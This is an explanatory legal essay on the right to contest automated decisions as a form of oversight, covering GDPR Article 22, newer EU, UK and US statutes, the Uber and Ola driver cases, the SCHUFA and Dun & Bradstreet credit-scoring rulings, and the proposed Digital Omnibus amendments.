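# The right to contest automated decisions as a form of oversight over AI

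## What the right to contest is, and how it could serve as oversight

The right to contest an automated decision lets a person challenge a decision that software has made about them and ask for a review that can reverse it. Its best-known form is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Several other legal systems have their own statutes. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study by Zuiderveen Borgesius for the Council of Europe, gives examples of such decisions: public bodies can use software to settle claims for pensions, housing assistance or unemployment benefits, employers can use it to select applicants, and banks can use it to grant credit.

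Lawyers mostly treat the right as a protection for the individual, but a challenge also checks the system behind the decision. If enough people bring challenges and somebody acts on the results, the right might work as oversight over AI. How well it works depends first on how hard it is for a person to use.

### One driver's path to a remedy

In October 2020 four former Uber drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon went to court in Amsterdam, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. They denied it, and nobody had reported it to the police, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*.

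Finding out that there had been a decision was easy. Each driver received a message announcing the deactivation, and Uber told them that it was final, as the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts. (Many adverse decisions are quieter than this. A job applicant whom software ranks near the bottom of a list may just never hear back.)

Finding out that a machine had made the decision was much harder. Uber's general privacy statement mentioned automated deactivation, but in court the company argued that people had decided. Its ERAF software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees of a risk team then had to agree on the outcome. Most of the argument was therefore about whether the decisions were "solely" automated, as EU Law Analysis (2021) noted. The drivers had to litigate a fact about Uber's internal workings that only Uber could know.

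Three of the four messages gave no specific reasons, and a driver who doesn't know which trips looked fraudulent can't explain them. When the drivers asked for the logic behind the decisions, Uber refused, saying that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets and that disclosure would help people get around them. That is a real concern for any fraud system, but the same argument could be used to refuse every request a wrongly accused driver could make.

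The drivers, who had worked in Britain and Portugal, complained that Uber had given them no appeal, so they sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The district court gave its first ruling in March 2021. The drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that three of the four decisions had been solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the result, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted those three drivers or let them give their side. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, the court considered the human review a "symbolic act". The fourth driver had attended a personal interview with Uber before the deactivation. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible, so Article 22 did not apply to that driver.

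The remedy was an order that Uber disclose the factors in its decisions and their general weight, so that the drivers could reasonably challenge them. By October 2023, three years after filing, two of the drivers still did not have this information, and the district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, growing by €4,000 a day, according to the union's own account in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

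In April 2021 the same district court ordered Uber to restore the deactivated accounts of another group of drivers within a week, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the judgment covered five British drivers and one Dutch driver, and the court gave it by default because Uber had not appeared. The judgment shows that reinstatement is a possible remedy, but it is weak evidence of how a contested case would end, since nobody argued Uber's side.

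A challenger must learn of the decision, learn that software made it, obtain reasons, file a challenge, be heard and get a remedy. If four in five people completed each of these six steps, about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) would get a remedy. The four-in-five rate is invented, and probably generous for some steps. Appeal statistics don't count the people who give up before filing.

### What Article 22 provides

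The Uber judges were applying the first paragraph of Article 22 in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore covers only decisions about a person in which no human had a real part. The decision must also change the person's legal position, for instance by ending a contract, or do something of comparable weight, such as refusing an online credit application.

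The rule covers automated decisions whether or not they involve profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. In Privacy Laws & Business (2025), four lawyers at the firm Covington illustrate the difference with speeding fines. A fine based purely on a speed camera's evidence is an automated decision but not necessarily profiling. If the authority tracks a motorist's habits over time and sets the fine accordingly, the decision also involves profiling.

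The second paragraph makes three exceptions, allowing a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the deciding organisation (the "controller") relies on contract or consent, the third paragraph requires it to provide safeguards, including "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. The fourth paragraph bars decisions under any of the exceptions from using sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest justifies it.

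The right to contest is fairly narrow, covering only solely automated decisions made under a contract or with consent. If a human really took part, Article 22 does not apply. If the decision was solely automated and no exception applies, it is unlawful from the start, and the person's complaint is that software should never have decided alone. If a statute authorises the decision, the third paragraph of Article 22 does not apply. The statute must then contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them. This matters a good deal for welfare and tax, where the authority for automation is likely to come from legislation. Even where the right does apply, the human intervention comes from the deciding organisation, which reviews its own work, and the text sets no standard for the review.

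For years scholars disagreed about whether the first paragraph bans such decisions by default or only gives people a right to invoke. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, explains that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that it is a ban with exceptions, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. Mike supports that reading with the practical argument that a right people must first discover and then assert places the burden on those least able to bear it. This is persuasive, but the same objection applies to the right to contest, because the ban now applies automatically while people must still invoke the safeguards in the third paragraph themselves.

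### The information a challenger can demand

Three other articles entitle people to the information they need to challenge a decision. Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects directly from the person, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere. Under both, the organisation has to tell people that it makes solely automated decisions about them and provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets a person request the same information at any time, including after a decision.

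A notice under Article 13 or 14 normally comes before there is a decision to explain, so it can only describe the system in general, though it can still be fairly concrete. Mike reports that when the Swedish regulator fined Klarna Bank in 2022, it expected the bank to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. The bank had listed only the types of data it used. Someone making a request under Article 15 after a decision can also ask about their own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment on credit assessments, the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of this access right is to let people make effective use of the safeguards in Article 22, including contestation.

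National courts still disagree on whether the duty to explain the logic applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22 or more widely. If the narrow view is right, an organisation can claim that a human was involved and use that claim to refuse the information needed to test it. The Amsterdam drivers avoided this only by first establishing that the decisions were based "solely" on automated processing. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on that day's appeal rulings against Uber and its competitor Ola, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms. The rulings came two and a half years after the first filing.

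The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already regulated automated decisions, and the GDPR, which replaced it, widened the protection. The European Commission has now proposed amendments that would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. An early compromise draft among the member states left that proposal out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and the European Parliament is due to settle its own in February, Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), so the 2016 text remains in force for now.

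### Contestation as a form of oversight

Contestation starts after a decision has caused harm, and it depends on the person harmed to challenge the decision. The Uber drivers had already lost their income on the platform when they began their challenge, and no review would have followed if they had done nothing. Most other methods of overseeing AI systems start earlier. Impact assessments are used to look for risks before an organisation switches a system on, and a human overseer can stop a bad decision before it is final. An audit also takes place after decisions are made, but the reviewer chooses which ones to check without waiting for a complaint.

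This dependence also skews which errors come to light through contestation. People challenge refusals and suspensions, but hardly anyone challenges a loan that software should not have approved, so errors in a person's favour go unnoticed.

But the affected person often knows things that the organisation does not, such as why a trip took the long way round. They also have a strong motive to look closely at their own case, which an overseer with several hundred cases to review may lack. And they can challenge a decision without anyone having predicted how the system would fail.

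As oversight, contestation might do three different jobs: correct the individual case, reveal systemic error and deter careless deployment.

Correction is the most direct of these. It works to the extent that people challenge wrong decisions and reviewers with real authority overturn them. For example, if reviewers reverse nine out of ten challenged decisions but only one wronged person in a hundred files a challenge, the right corrects less than 1% of wrong decisions.

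A systemic error is one defect that produces the same kind of wrong decision for many people. For example, Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. If such a rule treated driving around a closed road as an unnecessary detour, it would make the same mistake for every driver who met the closure. One successful challenge could in principle expose the problem for all of them. But someone would still have to notice that the cases are alike and change the rule, and the organisation could instead restore one account and leave the rule in place.

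Some defects do not show up in a single case. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that in the 1980s sorted its applications with a computer program based on earlier admissions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors had. A rejected applicant would have seen only one rejection, which would not have proved discrimination, because the pattern was visible only across many applications.

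Deterrence depends on money and reputation. Suppose preventing one wrong decision costs an organisation €10, 1% of wronged people contest, and half of those win. Each wrong decision then has a 0.5% chance of leading to a lost challenge, so prevention saves money only if losing a challenge costs more than €2,000. A reversal that only gives the person what they should have had may cost far less. Outside penalties change this calculation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a fine of nearly €825 million on Uber, which resulted from a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

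Success at one of these functions is no evidence of success at the others. Appeal statistics are mainly evidence about correction. Evidence about systemic error comes from what stopped the large failures, and evidence about deterrence comes from whether organisations changed their systems because they expected challenges.

Another argument for the right does not depend on any of these results. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity, as a protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, a person is owed a hearing even when the system makes fewer mistakes than people do. Rubber-stamping, where a human approves the machine's output without really assessing it, denies the person that hearing even when the output is correct. An Uber driver who really had cheated would still have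 been entitled to hear the accusation and reply to it.

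## What the statutes grant and where they stop

Under Article 22 a person can demand a hearing only if software made the decision alone. Lawmakers have since created other rights to question or challenge automated decisions. These rights differ in what triggers them, whether the organisation must notify people without being asked, whether it must give reasons, who reviews the decision and what the person can obtain.

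### Five newer laws

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, grants a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so its trigger is much wider than Article 22's, but it doesn't entitle the person to a review of the decision.

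The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, goes furthest, though only for people who work through apps such as Uber's. Platforms must tell them which kinds of decisions automated systems take or support. A platform that suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, must give the worker a written statement of reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so what a worker can claim depends on the national statute.

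The Amsterdam drivers would have started from a much better position under these rules. They would have received the reasons by the day of their deactivation, and their right to a review would not have depended on the human's role in the decision, because that right also covers decisions that software only supported.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now take solely automated decisions on almost any legal ground, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data. In exchange, for every significant decision of this kind, they must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards cover decisions that a statute authorises, which the third paragraph of the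 EU's Article 22 leaves out. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which software replaces or "substantially" replaces human judgement. A decision reviewed by a human falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Companies must give notice before they use the technology and, on request, explain its logic and the outcome. A company must also let consumers opt out in advance unless it lets them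 appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For some decisions about hiring and allocating work, it need not offer either, provided the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. A company that refuses someone must give the principal reasons and describe the AI's part in the decision. It must also let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature has since postponed the law and reopened its terms, so the 2024 text shows the law's original design but may not match what a resident can claim today.

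| Law | Trigger | Automatic notice | Reasons | Reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision under a contract or with consent | Yes, about the general logic | On request | A human at the deciding organisation | Review, with no set outcome |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on output from a listed high-risk system | Yes, under Article 26(11) | On request | None | Explanation only |
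| Platform Work Directive | Decision that an automated system takes or supports | Yes | In writing for suspensions, closures and refused pay | A human at the platform | Correction or compensation, and steps to prevent a repeat |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Information about the decision | A human at the deciding organisation | Review, with no set outcome |
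| California | Software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in listed fields | Yes, before use | On request | A human with power to overturn, if the company offers an appeal | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| Colorado, 2024 text | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Yes | Principal reasons for a refusal | A human, if technically feasible | Correction of data and an appeal |

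The AI Act has one of the widest triggers in the table but provides no review. The GDPR and the British articles provide a review only if software made the decision alone. Only the Platform Work Directive combines a wide trigger with a deadline and a defined remedy, and it covers a single sector. Where these laws provide a reviewer, the reviewer normally answers to the organisation that made the decision. An outsider looks at the case only if the affected person takes it to a regulator or a court.

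### When the AI Act's right begins

Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which has been in force since 27 July, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for certain obligations on Annex III systems, a delay meant to allow for late standards and guidance. The negotiators also agreed to set a fixed date for Article 26(11), the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

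The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. If the amendments postponed only the chapter on high-risk systems, the right to an explanation already applies. An employer could still reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules begin. Someone turned down for a job in December 2026 can therefore ask for an explanation but cannot be sure that the employer owes one. They may also not know that an AI system was used, since the duty to notify them is one of the postponed high-risk duties.

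### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws. Its stated aim, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, is to reduce the regulatory burden on "people, businesses and administrations".

Article 22 currently starts from a right and then lists exceptions to it. The bill would have started from a permission instead. Under the Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in three cases. These are the existing exceptions, but the one for contracts would have added that a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

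Suppose a lender lets software refuse online applications and relies on the contract exception. At present the lender has to justify its automation once, for all applicants, and a regulator can object that full automation isn't necessary, because employees could read the applications. Under the Commission's text that objection would fail, and some decisions that are now unlawful from the start would become lawful. Refused applicants would still have the right to contest, but each would have to bring a separate challenge, and many wouldn't.

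AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argues in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. That claim overstates the change in wording, because allowing such decisions "only" in the three listed cases still rules out all others, which is close to how the Court of Justice already reads the article. There is a fair worry that a court might interpret a list of permissions more generously than exceptions to a right, but the definite loosening is in the contract exception.

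Companies wanted that loosening. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying email of 22 April 2026 about Germany's negotiating position, argues that automated decisions make processes cheaper and faster, to the benefit of consumers as well as companies, and that dropping the disputed "necessity test" would give firms legal clarity. The Bundestag's lobby register published the email with the sender's name removed. The complaint about clarity has some merit, because almost any automated decision could in theory be taken by a person. The contract exception would therefore cover almost nothing if "necessary" were read strictly, and almost everything if it were read loosely. The email gives no figures for the savings and doesn't discuss what happens to people whom the software wrongly refuses.

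The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were unconvinced. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April a second draft had a new version of the article, which the lobbying email dismissed as practically the same as the existing law. Germany wanted to leave the article unchanged and amend only recital 38, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law.

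Germany also wanted to delete the word "automated" from that recital. The Commission had written that if several equally effective "automated" solutions exist, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. Without that word, the comparison might include human decision-making, and a lender whose employees could do the job equally well and less intrusively might have to use them. The email objected that companies would be unsure whether they had to consider a human alternative. The deletion could indeed have brought back much of the old necessity test.

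The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, restored the right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. The point about contracts is now in Recital 38, under which an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it. The recital also states the right itself, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

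Moving a rule from a law's articles into its recitals weakens it, because recitals can influence how courts read the law but don't bind as articles do. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-reform critique, objects that what is left of the reforms has largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. A lender could cite recital 38 to defend its automated refusals, and a regulator could answer that "necessary" in the article still means what it meant before. Companies would have a somewhat better argument, but the uncertainty they complained about would continue.

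The Council's May draft also corrects a faulty cross-reference in the Commission's version. The existing paragraph 3 attaches the right to contest to two of the exceptions listed in paragraph 2, but the Commission moved those exceptions into paragraph 1 without updating the reference. The Council's draft keeps the current wording of the safeguards, including human intervention and the right to contest, and they still don't cover decisions that legislation authorises.

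The member states' ambassadors were due to consider a negotiating mandate on 26 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), but the governments did not settle their position until 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany had wanted, among other things, a prior assessment of the reform's effects. If the May wording of Article 22 survived into the October position, the governments are asking to keep the current wording of the right to contest.

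Parliament has not yet taken a position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy. The campaign group noyb graded these amendments in its *Ranking* and judged the European People's Party, the largest group, the most hostile to privacy. Only the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores. The grades are noyb's own judgments and cover the whole package, so they can't predict a vote on Article 22, but they do make it risky to treat the committee draft as Parliament's final position.

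### Access requests and notices

The omnibus could also affect contestation by changing the articles that give challengers information. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber could have argued that the Amsterdam drivers had such a purpose, because they made their requests to get their livelihoods back. In its recital, the Commission also described overly broad requests as excessive and proposed a lower standard of proof for organisations that refuse them. But a driver who doesn't know which trips looked fraudulent can hardly make a narrow request. For people in that position, this part of the bill may have been more dangerous than the new Article 22.

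Turki reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that a study by the European Trade Union Institute similarly found that the bill as a whole weakens workers' data rights.

The Council's drafts replaced the Commission's test with a requirement that the organisation demonstrate an "abusive intention", for example by showing that the person offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. This is much safer for a driver with a real grievance. But the May draft's examples include using a right to harm a judicial procedure, and a company already facing a lawsuit might try to describe a claimant's request that way. The same draft would let data protection authorities charge for complaints or refuse them if they can demonstrate abusive intent.

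The bill would weaken notice requirements less than critics feared. It would excuse organisations from informing people in simple relationships, such as between a craftsman and a client, where the person can be expected to know the essentials already. AK Europa warns that reduced information duties will make people's rights harder to use. But both the Commission's and the Council's versions deny the exemption to organisations that take solely automated decisions, and the May recital also excludes employment and dealings with public authorities.

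The omnibus would also repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, a law for traders who sell through online platforms. That law requires a platform that suspends a trader to give reasons and, unless the platform is a small company, to handle the trader's complaint. These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision. The Council's February draft keeps the articles on suspensions and complaints in force until the end of 2032 because other laws, including the Platform Work Directive, refer to them.

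### What the laws leave out

The "solely" threshold remains in the GDPR and, with different wording, in the British and Californian rules. California's definition is the most useful to a challenger because it sets criteria that somebody can check, such as whether the reviewer had the authority to change the result. But the challenger still needs evidence, such as how long employees spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, and that evidence is in the organisation's own records. The Platform Work Directive and Colorado's 2024 text show that legislators can attach a right of review to decisions that software only influenced. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 does the same for loan applicants, who can ask the lender for a human review whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

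None of the laws in the table automatically suspends a decision while the person challenges it. Under the Platform Work Directive, a driver whose account the platform wrongly closed can lose two weeks' income even if the platform meets its deadline and admits the mistake. The GDPR gives organisations a month to respond to a request, and they can take two more months if the case is complex. Traders are slightly better protected, because the 2019 regulation generally requires a platform to give them 30 days' notice before it ends its service to them altogether.

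There are two objections to an automatic pause. A driver who really was defrauding passengers could continue during the review, and suspending a loan refusal would not pay out the money. These objections are weaker for decisions that take away something a person already has and lives on, such as a benefit. A legislature could limit the pause to those decisions and allow an exception for urgent risks.

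The laws also do little for other people affected by the same error. Under Article 22 an organisation can correct one decision and leave every similar one in place, and the Council's May draft would not change that. The Platform Work Directive comes closest to a wider duty, because a platform whose decision infringed a worker's rights must take steps to prevent such decisions in future. If a platform's fraud rule treated a detour around a closed road as cheating and closed several drivers' accounts, one driver's successful challenge should lead the platform to fix the rule. But the article on review does not require the platform to reopen the other accounts, so each of those drivers would have to file their own challenge.

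## How European courts have read the right

Article 22 doesn't define a "decision" or specify how much a human has to do before a decision stops being solely automated, so the courts have to settle both questions. National courts can refer such questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The national court then applies the CJEU's answers to the facts and decides who wins. A claimant can therefore get a favourable ruling from the CJEU and still wait years for the outcome of the case.

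### When a credit score counts as a decision

The credit bureau Schufa sells German lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay. It compares the person's data with data on groups of people who had a similar profile in the past, as Rijo explains in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026).

A lender rejected a loan application because of a Schufa score. The applicant, called OQ in the court papers, asked Schufa to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase some of the data. Schufa described its method only in broad terms. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ sued the state in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

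Article 22 seemed to apply to neither Schufa nor the lender. Schufa argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* points out that one of the lender's employees made the final decision, so the lender hadn't fully automated it. In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

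In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, which Schufa's software produced on its own. Article 22 also requires a significant effect, and the referring court in Wiesbaden had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

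The court was mainly concerned that Schufa's reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would owe the borrower no explanation. The lender might owe one but generally couldn't give it, because it doesn't know how Schufa calculates its scores. Companies could then escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The same judgment read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. Article 22's list of exceptions would make little sense if solely automated decisions were lawful until somebody objected.

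According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the score had really determined the decision to refuse OQ a loan, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether Schufa had met that exception's conditions.

The judgment gives a refused borrower somebody to question, but it also splits the remedy between Schufa and the lender. Schufa can explain or correct a score, but only the lender can grant the loan. As long as an employee takes the final decision, the lender can argue that its own part was not automated.

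### What a company has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK, citing an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the CJEU's press release. CK's credit score was actually good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal needed an explanation.

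An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The company still gave only limited explanations. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* recounts that the dispute that reached the EU Court of Justice in 2022 was about enforcing the order CK had already won.

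The CJEU (2025) held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so providing a complex formula or algorithm is not enough, and neither is describing every step of the calculation in detail. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

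Suppose a scoring formula has 40 weighted inputs. Sending customers the whole formula would help almost none of them. Telling a customer that two unpaid bills from 2023 lowered their score from 85 to 60 discloses far less, but it lets them check whether the bills were theirs.

Dun & Bradstreet had objected that an explanation would expose its trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to data if access would endanger a business secret, as datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The CJEU did not accept such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's in the particular case. The judge can examine the material without showing it to the claimant, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025,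 C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

This is a fair compromise because somebody independent sees the secret material, but the claimant, who knows best whether the data are right, may not see it. The procedure also requires a dispute in front of an authority or a court, so it hardly helps a customer who gets a vague letter citing trade secrets and doesn't want to litigate over €10 a month.

The Wiesbaden court applied the standard in OQ's case on 19 November 2025. It decided that Schufa had not explained which factors and weights produced OQ's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. General information was not enough, and Schufa had to explain how it had arrived at this particular score. The Hessian authority must now act against Schufa but can choose how, according to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce.

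The lawsuit dates from 2020, according to its docket number, given in the law journal HessVBl (2026) as 6 K 788/20.WI. Five years later, OQ had won an order telling a regulator to make Schufa explain itself. The lender was never a party to the case, so OQ could not have obtained the loan through it.

### How much a human has to do

Nobody in the credit cases seriously disputed that software had calculated the score, but the main dispute in the Amsterdam driver cases was over the role humans had played. The district court had accepted Uber's claim that people made the decisions, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, according to Fountain Court, a set of London barristers' chambers.

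Uber hadn't shown what its employees contributed, although it had the records of their work and the drivers didn't. The court was right to expect the company to produce the evidence, since otherwise an organisation could defeat any claim just by saying that a human had looked at the file. The fourth driver's case fell outside Article 22 because of an interview. An interview is a reasonable sign of real human involvement, although a company could hold one and ignore what it heard.

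The appeal court decided two other cases on the same day, which covered much more than dismissals. Both appear in *April 2023*, a record by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on work and pay. In one, Uber drivers asked how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. In the other, Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated trips. The court granted most of these requests. It also refused to let the companies use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

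These requests matter because a driver can lose income through many small decisions. If software offers a driver slightly worse trips every day, they may lose more over a year than from a week's suspension, and will never get a message about it.

Human involvement sometimes satisfies a court. An Austrian court distinguished meaningful human review from perfunctory review when it found that an employment algorithm complied with Article 22, according to a list of related rulings in PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits*.

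In assessing the human role, the Amsterdam court looked at what the employees did, while the CJEU in the SCHUFA case looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score. The fact that an employee signed off on the refusal did not change the CJEU's conclusion. Both approaches examine real influence on the decision, but neither sets a numerical threshold. If a lender's staff follow the score in 97% of cases, they may be approving it without scrutiny, or the score may be accurate. To tell which, a court would have to look at how they handled the cases in which the score was wrong.

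### Proving that the score mattered

After the SCHUFA judgment, a claimant in Germany still had to show that a lender had drawn strongly on the score. German courts disagreed about what was enough to show this. In May 2024 the regional court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk was enough and prohibited Schufa from automatically calculating and passing on the claimant's scores, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Another court awarded €3,000 in damages, reasoning that in highly automated mass-market business a bad Schufa result almost always leads to a refusal. Schufa said it would appeal these decisions.

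The regional court in Bayreuth also sided with a claimant. According to the headnotes of LG Bayreuth (2025), Schufa had to explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight. The headnotes also state that a person can claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes.

Several appeal courts were much stricter. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), Schufa had told three banks on one day in July 2022 that the claimant was a "very critical risk", with a 1.93% or 3.92% probability of payment. Few banks seem likely to lend on those figures, but the court didn't accept that the scores had played the determining role, because the claimant hadn't shown how a particular bank had reached its decision.

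Borrowers can rarely show this, because the bank holds the evidence. Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that Germany's civil courts had mostly continued with "business as usual" after the CJEU's rulings and found new arguments for their old case law.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four Schufa cases and eased the burden of proof considerably. Pfitzer (2026) describes one of them in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. In October 2023, Schufa had sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why. A court in Chemnitz rejected his request for an explanation. The appeal court in Dresden partly granted it, and Schufa appealed.

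The federal court agreed with the CJEU that calculating the score is itself a decision. But it held that Schufa owes an explanation only if the score affected the person, meaning that a third party relied heavily on it when deciding about a contract. The Dresden court had thought it didn't matter whether a third party had done so.

To prove the effect, a claimant now has to show that Schufa sent a score to a company and that this company or an affiliated one made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless Schufa casts doubt on that. For example, a claimant could use Schufa's table to show that it sent a score to a bank on 3 March, and then point to the bank's refusal on 4 March. The judges named six appeal courts, including Nuremberg, that had demanded too much proof.

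The federal court based the presumption on the principle that EU rights must be enforceable in practice. Three parties are involved and none has all the information, so the right would have had no practical effect without the presumption. Schufa also pointed out that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges replied, in effect, that this duty does not show how much weight a bank actually gives the score.

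If the presumption holds, Schufa has to explain how it rated each type of data, how it weighed the types against each other, and why there were obvious oddities, such as the widely differing scores. It cannot refuse by citing trade secrets only in general terms.

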